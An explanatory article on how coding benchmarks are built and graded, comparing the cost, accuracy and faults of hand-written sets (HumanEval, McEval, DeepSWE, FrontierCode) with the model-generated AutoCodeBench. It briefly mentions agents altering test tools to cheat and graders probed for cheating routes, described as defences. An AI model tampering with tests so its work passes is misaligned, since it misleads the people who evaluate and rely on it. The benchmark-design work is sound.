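# Human-written and model-generated test sets for code models: cost, accuracy and quality

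## What a coding test problem contains and who can make it

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. Researchers measure how well it does this by giving it a benchmark, a fixed set of programming problems, and running its answers against tests. The practice took its present form with *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which described Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and released HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, to measure it. The researchers wrote every problem by hand because Codex had learned from a large part of GitHub, the site where programmers publish their code, and GitHub already held solutions to problems from many sources. For example, more than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

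Most earlier researchers scored generated code by how closely its text resembled a known good answer. This works badly, because two programs can look different and do the same thing. Chen and colleagues tried BLEU, a standard measure of text similarity, on Codex's answers and found that wrong ones often scored higher than right ones, so they tested the answers by running the code.

### The parts of one problem

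Problem 47 in HumanEval is to find the median of a list, which is the middle value when the numbers are sorted. The problem is small enough to examine in full, using the copy of the data that OpenAI keeps on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets.

The function signature, `def median(l: list)`, fixes the function's name and input so that the tests can call it. The specification below it tells the model what to write, using one sentence that asks for the median of the elements and two worked examples. The model sees only these two parts. The benchmark's makers withhold the tests and a reference solution, which is an answer they believe to be correct. The reference solution for this problem sorts the list and returns the middle element if the length is odd, or the average of the two middle elements if it is even. The tests are five inputs with their expected outputs.

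| Input | Expected output | What the input exercises |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | odd length, unsorted |
| -10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20 | 8.0 | even length, a negative and a very large value |
| 5 | 5 | a single element |
| 6, 5 | 5.5 | even length, fractional result |
| 8, 1, 3, 9, 9, 2, 7 | 7 | a repeated value |

The tests run in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because nobody has read the model's program before it runs and it might delete files or open a network connection. Chen and colleagues put a layer of software between the program and the host machine, and added firewall rules that blocked all connections except the ones the experiment needed.

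Many benchmarks add a difficulty label. *CodeEval* (2026), a Python benchmark for teaching-style topics, rates each problem 1, 2 or 3, for beginner, intermediate or advanced. HumanEval has no such field, but its paper measures difficulty directly for three example problems, which Codex had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of solving in a single attempt. A label records its author's opinion, which may not match the measured pass rate.

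### Who decides what the right output is

Each test needs a source for its expected output, such as the 8.0 for the second input in the table. Testers call this source the oracle. It can be a person who works out the answer on paper, an existing program whose output on that input the benchmark's makers store, or a model's own solution, run in a sandbox with its output stored in the same way.

HumanEval checks answers in several ways. For problem 53, which adds two numbers, the test draws 100 random pairs and compares each answer with the sum. For problem 32, which finds a root of a polynomial, the test checks that the polynomial is close to zero at the returned value, so it needs no stored expected output. Problem 33 has a mistake in its oracle. Its first three tests compare the model's function with a function called `sort_third`, presumably meant to be the reference solution. But the scoring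 program joins the model's answer and the tests into one file, where `sort_third` is the model's answer, so these tests compare the answer with itself. Only the other four tests, which contain fixed outputs, can catch a wrong result.

### From tests to a pass rate

A model solves a problem if its answer passes every test, and it gets no credit for passing only some of them. The pass rate, written pass@1, is the share of problems the model solves on a single attempt.

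Models give different answers on different attempts, so one run is noisy. Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 answers to each problem and counted the c answers that passed. They then estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, as the average over all problems of

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the 200 include no correct one. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. If 50 of the 200 answers to the median problem pass, the problem adds 0.25 to the average for pass@1 and about 0.95 to the average for pass@10, which is why scores with a large k look so much better. Codex had a pass@1 of 28.8% and a pass@100 of 70.2%. GPT-3, the general model on which OpenAI had based it, solved nothing.

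With 164 problems, each one is worth about 0.6 of a percentage point. Ten bad problems could move a score by six.

### How tests give the wrong verdict

Tests can pass an answer that does not meet the specification (a false acceptance) or fail one that does (a false rejection).

The five median tests catch obvious mistakes: forgetting to sort, dropping repeated values, and rounding the average down. But every input in the table consists of whole numbers, so an answer that first converts each element to a whole number, with `sorted(int(x) for x in l)`, passes all five. Given 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, it returns 2 instead of the correct median, 2.5. Passing this wrong answer is a false acceptance, and it raises the model's score.

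Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found a real example in HumanEval's problem 58, which asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's answer sorted them, then converted them to a set, a Python structure that does not keep order. HumanEval's tests happened not to expose the error. To find more such errors, the team asked ChatGPT for about 30 tricky inputs per problem, altered those automatically to get up to 1,000 more, and compared each answer's output with a reference solution's. Their enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per problem, compared with fewer than ten in the original. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% on HumanEval to 76.2% on HumanEval+.

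False rejections usually come from ambiguous problem text. *McEval* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a hand-written benchmark in 40 languages, illustrates its format with a median problem whose whole text is "Find the median number given list". This doesn't specify what to do when the list has an even length. The usual convention is to average the two middle values, but some definitions take the lower one, as `median_low` in Python's standard library does. An answer following that definition returns 5 for the list 6, 5, and fails a test that expects 5.5. A median example in *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024) removes the ambiguity with one more sentence, which tells the programmer to average the two middle numbers when the length is even.

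HumanEval's wording has a worse fault. The second worked example in problem 47 gives the median of -10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20 as 15.0, while the test for the same list uses 8.0. The test is right, because the middle values of the sorted list are 6 and 10. The example averages 10 and 20, the fourth and fifth values, instead of the third and fourth. No answer can match both the example and the test, so a model passes if its code computes the actual median and disregards the example.

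Reference solutions can be wrong too, and so can the expected outputs computed from them. Liu and colleagues rewrote HumanEval's solutions, compared old with new, and found defects in 18 of the originals (11%). Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The date-checking solution combined "and" with "or" without brackets, so it rejected the 31st of every month. The error went unnoticed because HumanEval's tests included no such date. If the makers had used that solution to compute expected outputs for a larger test set that included such dates, every correct answer would have failed.

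Careful people wrote all of these tests, so the label "hand-written" does not guarantee that a benchmark is sound. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the report on a family of open code models, explains that it switched to the enlarged tests because the original benchmarks had tests too weak to catch subtle bugs, as well as wrong tests and ambiguous problem texts that penalised reasonable answers.

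### HumanEval today

HumanEval no longer separates the leading models. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) ran current models on HumanEval+ and on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long tasks in whole software projects. Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, scored 96.40% on HumanEval+, and Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters, scored 96.06%. On DeepSWE, they scored 75.17% and 15.53%, respectively.

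Good models have little room left to outscore one another on HumanEval or HumanEval+. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, put leading models at 95% or above on the original HumanEval and attribute most of the remaining failures to errors in the dataset. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports on a small sample of five models and 24 HumanEval+ problems, in which 3–12% of first answers were wrong. The mistakes were ordinary logic errors, such as a loop that stops one step early. The two accounts are compatible because HumanEval+ has repaired reference solutions and the original does not.

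The scores may also be too high because of contamination, meaning that a benchmark's problems or solutions were in a model's training data. HumanEval's problems were written by hand, which protected them only until they were published. In *EvoCodeBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) applied a leakage detector to GPT-3.5 and found a leak ratio of 41.47% for HumanEval, against 1.75% for problems they had taken from newly created projects.

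### Five ways to make a problem

Someone who wants a new median problem can write it themselves, as HumanEval did. They can search a software project's history for a developer's fix to a median function and use the bug report as the specification, which is how SWE-bench built its problems from GitHub. They can translate the Python problem into another human language or another programming language, as MultiPL-E did when it translated HumanEval into 18 programming languages. They can have a model draft the problem and a programmer correct it, as BigCodeBench did for Python problems that use software libraries. Or they can leave all of it to a model, as AutoCodeBench did.

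| Route | Who supplies the specification | Who supplies the solution | What serves as the oracle | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | An annotator, a person paid to write problems, or the researchers themselves | The same person, as a rule | That person's own working, or their solution when run | HumanEval |
| Taken from a project's history | Whoever reported the bug or requested the feature | The project's developers; their change is the "gold patch" | The project's own tests, checked against the gold patch | SWE-bench |
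| Translated | The original author, by way of a converter, a translator or a model | Often nobody, since the tests are enough to grade an answer | The original expected outputs, rewritten for the new language | MultiPL-E |
| Drafted by a model, corrected by people | A model, then an editor | A model, then an editor | The solution when run, with a person checking the outputs | BigCodeBench |
| Generated wholly by a model | A model | A model | The model's own solution, run in a sandbox | AutoCodeBench |

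Running code in a sandbox is not enough as an oracle, because it shows what the code returns, not what the specification asked for. Suppose a model writes both the median problem and its solution, and the solution mistakenly averages the fourth and fifth of six sorted values instead of the third and fourth. For the long list, the sandbox then returns 15.0, the same wrong number that a person left in HumanEval's text. That becomes the expected output, so the test rejects every correct answer and passes every answer with the same mistake. A person who works out one even-length case by hand will notice the error, but running the same code again will not reveal it.

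A project's history gives a more reliable oracle, because developers wrote the code for their own use and had reasons to get it right. The problem description is weaker, because the person who filed the bug report was writing to colleagues who knew the software, and did not know that a model would later have to pass a set of tests using only that report.

Few benchmarks fit a single row of the table, because "human-annotated" and "generated" describe parts of a problem, and one benchmark can be both. HumanEval+ has specifications that people wrote, test inputs that started with a set from ChatGPT, and expected outputs from solutions that people rewrote. DeepSWE, as Kadam describes it, consists of 113 tasks that its makers wrote from scratch, with hand-written checks, inside 91 existing projects. For EvoCodeBench, Li and colleagues instead took 275 functions and their tests from 25 GitHub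 projects, so working developers wrote both the solutions and the oracle. They considered the descriptions too laborious to write by hand, so they had a model write them and label the problems by subject. Human reviewers judged 96.7% of the model's descriptions comparable to human-written ones.

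## Having people write the problems

Chai and colleagues, who made the 40-language benchmark McEval, described in unusual detail whom they hired, what instructions they gave, how they checked the results and what they paid.

Ten software developers were recruited from universities, tested on their programming skills, and assigned languages they knew. At least one person other than its author had to check each problem, so every language needed two people who could write it. If the ten did all the writing and checking themselves, they covered eight languages each on average. The languages included AWK, Tcl, Emacs Lisp and Visual Basic.

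### How McEval's annotators worked

In a training session, the annotators received a finished example problem for each language and detailed rules for labelling difficulty. They could use only reference material with permissive licences. They also had to reread each problem to check that the description contained everything needed to solve it, the worked examples were correct, the reference solution ran, and the tests covered the function thoroughly.

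This produced 2,007 problems, about 50 per language, with 10,086 test cases, or about five per problem. The annotators rated 1,221 problems easy, 401 medium and 385 hard.

Chai and colleagues give two different accounts of their review. In the main text, at least two annotators work on each problem independently and settle their differences by discussion or by asking a senior annotator. Three volunteers then check that the set is more than 90% accurate and correct the errors. In the appendix, one annotator writes the problem and its tests, and another reviews the finished work. Three senior annotators then measure the share of tests that pass. If more than 90% pass, they review and correct the data further; otherwise they send it back.

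The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the procedure. Two people who each solve a problem without seeing the other's answer will sometimes disagree, and their disagreements reveal ambiguous wording. A reviewer who reads the author's solution beside the description already knows what the author meant, and so can easily miss an ambiguity. The 90% is also based on people's judgments of whether the problems are correct in one version, but only on whether the code runs and matches its tests in the other. Neither version includes a count of disagreements or corrections, so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

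### What a passing reference solution proves

In the last step, every reference solution had to pass all of its own tests. This catches crashes, typing errors and tests that contradict the solution, but it cannot show that the tests match the specification. Some of the example problems that Chai and colleagues print pass this check and are still faulty.

One problem asks for a function in R, a language for statistics, that returns the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of integers. For 1, 7, 3, 5, 9, 4, 8 the answer is 4, from 1, 3, 5, 8. The reference solution passes both of its tests, which use lists of seven and eight numbers, but it crashes on a list with one number, where the correct result is 1. Its loop, written `2:n`, is meant to run from the second position to the last. When n is 1, R counts down from 2 to 1 instead of skipping the loop, and the program fails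 when it looks for a second element. The specification allows one-number lists, but neither test uses one, so a model's answer with the same bug also passes, which is a false acceptance.

One AWK problem has the opposite flaw, a test that can reject correct answers. AWK is a tool for processing text files column by column, and the problem asks for the full names and ID numbers of donors whose ID begins with 41. The test runs the reference command and the model's command on the same file and requires identical output. The reference solution cannot fail because the test compares it with itself. The specification explains that joining the first two columns gives the full name, but it sets no output format. An answer that prints "ZhangDandan" without a space, or puts a comma before the ID, meets the specification but fails the test.

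A Shell problem has a smaller error. One of its tests correctly expects 2, but its failure message gives the expected value as 1. The message appears only when an answer fails, so a passing reference solution never triggers it.

A second person who wrote a solution from the description alone could have found the AWK fault, and a few more inputs would have exposed the R fault.

### GPT-4 wrote the drafts

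Chai and colleagues describe McEval as coming "from human handwriting", and label it "Hand-Written" in a table that contrasts it with translated benchmarks such as MultiPL-E. In the appendix, they explain that they drafted the questions and solutions with the help of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, using reference material from programming sites such as Luogu, Codewars and W3Schools. They list four faults in the drafts:

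- descriptions that left out information needed to solve the problem
- inconsistent difficulty levels
- tests that were too simple
- tests that were wrong

The annotators then revised and tested the drafts. In the same passage, Chai and colleagues write that the annotators used the websites only for inspiration and created the questions manually. This is consistent with revising drafts only if "manually" includes editing what a model wrote. Chai and colleagues do not report how many drafts had each fault or how much of the text the annotators changed.

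A model drafted McEval's problems and people corrected them, so the price per problem mostly covers editing. Writing problems from scratch would probably cost more. Chai and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo on McEval, where it solved 63.4% of the problems. It may have had an advantage because it had helped to draft them.

Two of the Rust problems that Chai and colleagues print as examples are HumanEval's problems 1 and 3, almost word for word, although they state that their problems do not come from HumanEval or from MBPP, a similar set of short Python problems. One keeps the original's misspelling, "fallls". Both probably came from one of HumanEval's translations into Rust. Two copies are little evidence about the other 2,005 problems, but they show that the review did not include a search for copies. A model trained on HumanEval would already have had these problems in its training data.

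### What $12,000 paid for

The ten annotators received the equivalent of $6 per problem, which also covered checking the questions and answers. The total for about 2,000 problems was about $12,000, or $300 per language at 50 problems each. Annotators earned about $1,200 on average for writing or correcting about 200 problems and reviewing other people's.

Chai and colleagues do not report hours, so the hourly wage is unknown. If correcting a draft and reviewing it took 40 minutes in total, $6 would be $9 an hour.

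The relevant cost for McEval is $6 per function. McEval counts 16,031 items, which would cost only $0.75 each, but most of them are derived from the same 2,007 functions. In 2,007 items, the model describes a function in English and then has to rebuild it from its own description. In another 12,017, the model has to fill in missing lines of a function. Each function therefore appears about eight times, usually with the same tests. The extra items measure other skills but add no new problems, and one faulty test can spoil all eight.

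The $12,000 is almost exactly 2,000 times $6, so it doesn't include the computers, GPT-4 access, workplace, free meals and souvenirs that Chai and colleagues provided. It also leaves out their own time, which must have been considerable, since they had to write difficulty rules for 40 languages and install a compiler or interpreter for nearly all of them, from Fortran to Vim's scripting language. A team that works in one language would avoid most of that expense, but it would still have to pay for designing the guidelines and for the final review.

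### What 50 problems can measure

A pass rate on 50 problems is an estimate of how a model would do on all the similar problems someone could have written. If the true rate is p and the set has n problems, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 0.6 and n = 50, this gives 0.136, or about 14 percentage points either way. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 60% of McEval's C problems, which is consistent with a true rate from 46% to 74%.

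Each problem counts for two percentage points, so small differences within one language mean little. In Python, GPT-4 Turbo scored 78% and GPT-4o scored 76%, a difference of one problem. In Scala, they scored 66% and 32%, a gap far too large for the choice of problems to explain. A set of this size can therefore show that a model is bad at a language, but can't rank two models that are both decent at it.

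Over all 2,007 problems, the margin of error shrinks to about two points. That is still larger than the gaps between the models at the top of the table, where GPT-4o scored 65.2%, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 64.6% and GPT-4 Turbo 63.4%.

The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of problems, so halving it takes four times as many, or 200 per language. At McEval's rate, that would cost $1,200 per language and $48,000 for all 40 languages. A margin of five points would take about 370 problems per language, which would cost roughly $2,200 per language and $89,000 in total. Faulty problems are a separate source of error, and buying more problems of the same quality does not reduce it. If the tests reject correct answers on one problem in ten, a perfect model scores 90% however large the set is.

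### Hours per problem

Working hours are easier to compare across projects than pay, because wages differ so much between countries. Li and colleagues report that ClassEval, a set of 100 problems that each ask for a whole Python class, took 500 person-hours, and that DevEval, a set of 1,874 problems, took 674. That is five hours per problem for ClassEval and about 22 minutes for DevEval.

The main reason for the gap is probably where the code came from. DevEval's problems come from 117 existing projects, so the functions were already written and the annotators mostly had to describe and label them. ClassEval's problems stand alone, so people had to invent, solve and test each class. Comparing the two totals directly would make DevEval's makers look more than ten times as efficient, because their total leaves out the work of the projects' original developers.

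The hours also put McEval's $6 in perspective. Paying that for a ClassEval problem would mean a wage of $1.20 an hour.

### DeepSWE: experts write the graders

The expert-written test sets of 2026 evaluate agents, which are models that work on their own inside a software project, reading files, running commands and changing code in several places. The problems are larger and take more effort to write. Kadam names two of these sets, DeepSWE and FrontierCode, among the benchmarks that dominate this year's model releases.

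Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 tasks in TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. According to Datacurve, the reference solutions average 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench, and both take their tasks from projects' histories.

In the instructions for its *DeepSWE* tasks, Datacurve explains that each hand-written grader runs the finished software and checks the behaviour described in the prompt, so an agent can choose its own function names and structure. Reviewers can use the reference solution to check a task by hand, but it plays no part in grading. This avoids the fault in McEval's AWK problem, where an answer had to reproduce the reference command's output character for character.

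Since version 1.1, the system has also graded solutions in a separate container. It extracts the agent's changes as a patch and applies them to a clean copy of the project. An agent that altered the test tools in its own workspace, by accident or to cheat, would gain nothing.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, points out that nobody has merged the solutions into the original projects, so a model cannot have learned them from the projects' own code. This protection is weaker now that Datacurve has published the tasks on GitHub.

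Datacurve's main evidence for the quality of its graders is an audit it ran itself. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026), Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from DeepSWE and 30 from SWE-Bench Pro, and ran ten model configurations three times on each task, for 900 runs per benchmark. A model judge, a language model that decides whether an answer is right, then gave its own verdict on every run.

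| | Grader passed a wrong answer | Grader failed a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

If these are shares of all runs, the judge disagreed with about 32% of SWE-Bench Pro's verdicts and 1.4% of DeepSWE's. Datacurve's summary rounds the SWE-Bench Pro figures to 8% and 25%.

The audit's 900 runs come from only 30 tasks. Errors cluster because a test that requires one function name will fail nearly every correct answer to its task, so the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 900. Even if none of 30 sampled tasks were faulty, up to a tenth of the full set could be. The judge can also make mistakes, and it may share them with the models it is judging. The error rate is only 1.4%, so the judge's mistakes could account for much of it or hide other errors.

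Datacurve also has a commercial interest in the audit's finding that expert-written tasks are far more reliable than tasks taken from GitHub. It sells code written by skilled engineers to companies that train models, so the finding is good advertising. Its founders, Ge and Lee, argue in their launch notice, *Datacurve*, that such data is hard to get. AI Engineer, a conference organiser that profiles companies in the field, reports that Datacurve has signed multimillion-dollar contracts with AI labs.

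None of this makes the audit wrong, and its finding about SWE-Bench Pro has independent support. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, engineers who reviewed the benchmark identified 34.1% of its tasks as broken. OpenAI counted tasks and Datacurve counted runs, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but both are high. The 1.4% for DeepSWE comes from Datacurve alone, and it would be more convincing if someone with no stake in either benchmark had repeated the audit with human judges.

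### FrontierCode: maintainers decide what they would accept

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, hired more than 20 developers to write the tasks in FrontierCode. They maintain the open-source projects the tasks come from, so they already decide which changes to accept. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 projects. Each task took its maintainer more than 40 hours.

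Each maintainer turned this judgement into a list of criteria. Some are blockers, which a change must satisfy for the maintainer to accept it, and the rest concern qualities such as style and readability. An answer that misses a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

Ordinary tests check only part of an agent's work. One additional check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they must fail; if they pass, they do not detect the problem. Another limits which files the agent may change and by how much. A model judge scores qualities such as readability against written instructions. Where many designs would be acceptable, another model adapts the tests to the names and wording the agent chose. This reduces false rejections, but the model could also adapt a test to a mistake.

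Under McEval's rule, only one program, the reference solution, has to pass. In FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues address this gap by requiring the problem's author to test the grading with other solutions. The author first tries to get a wrong or incomplete solution through, as a lazy or hostile programmer might, and then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and confirms that it passes. Devin also looks for ways to cheat. The author then writes four more solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out between 0 and 100%. An experienced lead and a Cognition researcher review the result, and the researchers solve a random subset of the tasks themselves.

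The two faulty McEval problems show what this would catch. A second valid AWK command with different spacing would have failed the test at once, and the author would have had to fix either the test or the specification. Catching the R bug would have taken more luck, since somebody would have had to think of trying a list with one number.

Relying on maintainers' judgement can mean rejecting code that produces the right output. In one of the published tasks, the agent must create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and use it for every warning in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, called the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the same stream. The output is what the maintainer wanted, but the answer fails because a blocker requires the whole message to go through the new function.

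Lu and colleagues defend the rejection on the ground that the agent's version will break if somebody later makes the function write elsewhere. That is a sensible objection that a reviewer might well raise. But the task description does not mention multi-line messages, so whether this is a false rejection depends on how much of a maintainer's taste belongs to the specification. Lu and colleagues hold that an agent should infer it from the code, as a human contributor would. Someone who only wants to know whether the program works would disagree. A second maintainer of the same project might disagree too, and Lu and colleagues do not report how often that happens.

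Cognition's claim about accuracy is also loose. At the top of the announcement, it writes that FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false acceptance than SWE-Bench Pro. Further down, the 81% refers to errors of both kinds, and the comparison is with other leading benchmarks in general. The only method Cognition describes is an analysis of agents' runs, which outsiders cannot repeat because it does not plan to release the tasks, in order to avoid contamination. DeepSWE's tasks are public, so anyone can check them, but models can also be trained on them.

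Cognition released a second version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), in October. The company reports that the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in the first version. Human and automated reviewers often found that the accepted code mishandled unusual cases. One agent found a security hole in a project's accepted code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. So a project's own fix can't be assumed to be correct, although some of the differences may only reflect the stricter requirements that Cognition added.

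The newer tasks also separate models better. The eight models that Cognition compared scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 and between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on both.

### The price of an expert's task

Neither DeepSWE nor FrontierCode seems to have a published price per task. Datacurve pays engineers through a platform where they compete for bounties, and University of Waterloo's *CS-led startup secures $17.7M to transform AI training data* reports that it has paid $1 million in total. That money covers the data it collects for customers, so dividing it by 113 tasks would not give a price per task.

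FrontierCode's 150 tasks took more than 40 hours each, or over 6,000 hours in total. That is about three years of full-time work for one person, not counting the reviewers' time. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, a rough estimate of the cost is at least $2,000 per task and $300,000 for the whole set. Experienced maintainers may well charge more.

The table puts the labour beside the margin of error each set would give for a model that solves 60% of the problems.

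| Set | Problems | Published labour or pay | Per problem | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McEval, one language | about 50 | about $300 | $6 | ±14 points |
| McEval, all languages | 2,007 | about $12,000 | $6 | ±2 points |
| ClassEval | 100 | 500 hours | 5 hours | ±10 points |
| DevEval | 1,874 | 674 hours | 22 minutes | ±2 points |
| DeepSWE | 113 | none found | unknown | ±9 points |
| FrontierCode 1.0 | 150 | over 6,000 hours | over 40 hours | ±8 points |

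FrontierCode took about nine times as many hours as DevEval, and its margin of error is four times as wide. Running each model five times on every task, as Cognition does, reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts but cannot make up for having only 150 tasks. The extra hours went into making each verdict reliable. They are worth spending when tasks are large and open-ended, because the grader has to judge many possible designs. For short functions like those in McEval, a few more test inputs and a second person's independent solution would remove many of the same faults in far fewer hours.

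## Having a model write the problems and tests

People wrote or corrected every problem in FrontierCode and McEval. In August 2025, a team at Tencent, the Chinese internet company, released a benchmark produced by a sequence of automatic steps. *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,920 problems in 20 programming languages, with about ten test cases each. People were involved only at the end, when they checked the quality.

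### AutoCodeBench step by step

AutoCodeBench's pipeline starts with code and ends with the question, whereas a person writing a programming problem normally starts with the question. It uses three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company: DeepSeek-V3-0324, a general model; DeepSeek-R1-0528, which reasons at length before it answers; and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a smaller and weaker code model.

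| Step | Who or what does it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick a piece of real code as a seed | Drawn from Stack-Edu, a collection of educational code from GitHub | A function, class or file |
| 2. Rework it into a solution and invent test inputs | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A program that runs on its own, and two sets of inputs |
| 3. Run the solution on the inputs | Sandbox | One output per input |
| 4. Combine inputs and outputs | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Public tests and private tests |
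| 5. Write the problem text | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | The specification |
| 6. Remove easy problems | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | A harder set |
| 7. Remove faulty problems | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | A cleaner set |
| 8. Balance the subjects | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | The final set |

In step 2, the model is prompted to simplify code that does too much, make trivial code more challenging, and cut anything awkward to test, such as drawing plots or reading files. The resulting solution can therefore differ greatly from the programmer's original code, and it has never been used in practice. The model also writes a public set of at most three ordinary test inputs and a private set of at least seven, including boundary cases such as empty lists.

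In step 4, the model turns each input and its recorded output into an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if an answer returns a different output for that input. The prompt includes an instruction not to add or change any case.

Step 5, writing the problem text, needed the most guidance. Models often left out essential information, such as the name of the function that the tests call. Chou and colleagues therefore require the text to name the language, describe the task unambiguously, name every function and class that the tests use, define the input and output formats, and include the public tests as examples. The text must not hint at the solution. Only the Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Shell problems started from seeds. For the other 14 languages, a model translated spare problems from those six.

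In step 6, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite attempts each problem ten times, and the pipeline discards a problem if all ten attempts succeed. This removed 25.1% of the Python problems. In step 7, DeepSeek-R1-0528 acts as a critic. It reads each problem's text beside its tests, assumes that the text is right, and checks:

- whether names in the tests match names in the text
- whether the tests depend on chance
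- whether they test what the problem is about
- whether they allow for rounding errors in decimals
- whether they swallow errors and so hide failures
- whether they demand anything that the text leaves out
- whether they cover the task thoroughly

Finally, DeepSeek-V3-0324 labels each problem by subject, and the pipeline draws from the subjects in turn so that none of them dominates.

### The solution becomes the oracle

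A simpler method is to have a model write the expected outputs together with the inputs. Chou and colleagues give KodCode, a set of synthetic Python problems, as an example. The model then has to predict what a program will return without running it, and it can easily make mistakes on anything longer than a few operations. Running the solution in a sandbox removes these mistakes, because each expected output comes from a real program.

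But no step computes the right output independently. Suppose that DeepSeek-V3 writes this median function in step 2:

```python
def median(numbers):
    s = sorted(numbers)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

The solution is correct for lists of odd length. For [1, 2, 3, 4], half the length is 2. Python counts from 0, so position 2 holds 3, the upper of the two middle values. The sandbox records 3, although the median is 2.5. Step 4 then runs the solution against the finished tests, which it is bound to pass.

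Whether this does any harm depends on step 5. The model that writes the text can read the code, so it may ask for "the middle element, or the upper of the two middle elements". The problem is then valid, if slightly odd. If the text asks for "the median", a correct answer returns 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4] and fails, while an answer with the same mistake passes. An attentive solver could still spot the convention if the text included this input as a public example, but it may well be in the private set, because the prompt reserves unusual cases for that set.

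The difficulty filter does not catch the fault either. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite would probably write the ordinary median and fail all ten attempts, so the filter would keep the problem. Chou and colleagues also use these attempts to rate difficulty, and they count a problem as hard if the model never solves it. The faulty median problem would therefore be one of the benchmark's 2,428 hard problems, which make up 62% of the total.

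The filter also raises the share of faulty problems, because the problems it removes, which a weak model solves in all ten attempts, are usually sound. If 100 of 1,000 problems are faulty and the filter removes 251 sound ones, the faulty share rises from 10% to 13.4%. The pipeline uses the ten attempts only to measure difficulty, but they could also help find faulty problems. When all ten answers agree with one another but not with the stored output, that output may be wrong.

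This leaves the critic to catch the error. A strong reasoning model that reads "return the median" beside a test expecting 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] may well notice the contradiction. The seven checks don't include working out the expected outputs, though the printed prompt has a catch-all entry for other defects.

The critic removed at least 22% of the problems. Chou and colleagues scored five models on a sample of 3,600 problems before and after each filter, mainly to see whether the pipeline favours DeepSeek's models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 17.1% to 22.0% after the critic's rejects were removed. Even if the model had failed every rejected problem, the set would have had to shrink to 78% of its size (17.1/22.0) for the score to rise that much. Some of the rejected problems were presumably sound but hard, since a critic rejects some good problems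 as well as accepting some bad ones.

### What the annotators found

Chou and colleagues then had six professional annotators check finished problems in the six languages that had not needed translation. For each problem, an annotator saw the text, the tests and a written assessment by DeepSeek-R1-0528, and marked the problem valid or invalid. The annotators judged 87.6% of the problems valid.

| Language | Judged valid | Solved by at least one model | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 if faulty problems were removed (estimate) |
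|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 83.5% | 61.7% | 40.3% | 48% |
| C++ | 88.0% | 71.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| Java | 86.0% | 76.1% | 55.9% | 65% |
| JavaScript | 89.0% | 58.2% | 38.6% | 43% |
| Go | 86.0% | 65.4% | 37.2% | 43% |
| Shell | 93.3% | 68.6% | 51.6% | 55% |
| Average | 87.6% | 66.9% | 44.6% | 51% |

Chou and colleagues do not state how many problems the annotators saw. The annotators cannot have seen the whole final set, because AutoCodeBench has 196 Python problems and no whole number of valid ones gives the reported 83.5% (163 would be 83.2% and 164 would be 83.7%). If the sample was 100 problems per language, the margin of error is about 2.6 points for the average and about five to seven points for each language.

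The design also makes the 87.6% figure more likely to be too high than too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528 had approved every problem in step 7, and the annotators read its reasoning before giving their own verdicts. People who read a fluent argument that a test is fine will miss some faults they would have found alone. The annotators were also told to accept tests that leave out boundary cases, so the check is a poor measure of false acceptance. The R problem in McEval that crashed on a list with one number would probably have counted as valid.

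The most common fault was an incomplete description. Some tests called a function or class that the description never named, despite the rule against this. Others required an exact sentence as output in an unusual case, such as an error message, but the description didn't give the wording. The model can easily overlook such omissions because it already has the solution and the tests when it writes the description.

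Chou and colleagues say they saw similar faults in BigCodeBench, which they call manually annotated, and conclude that people also find it hard to write complete problems. They give no count. But a model drafted BigCodeBench's problems and programmers corrected them, so these faults suggest that human correction does not remove all omissions, but cannot show how often people make them when they write from scratch.

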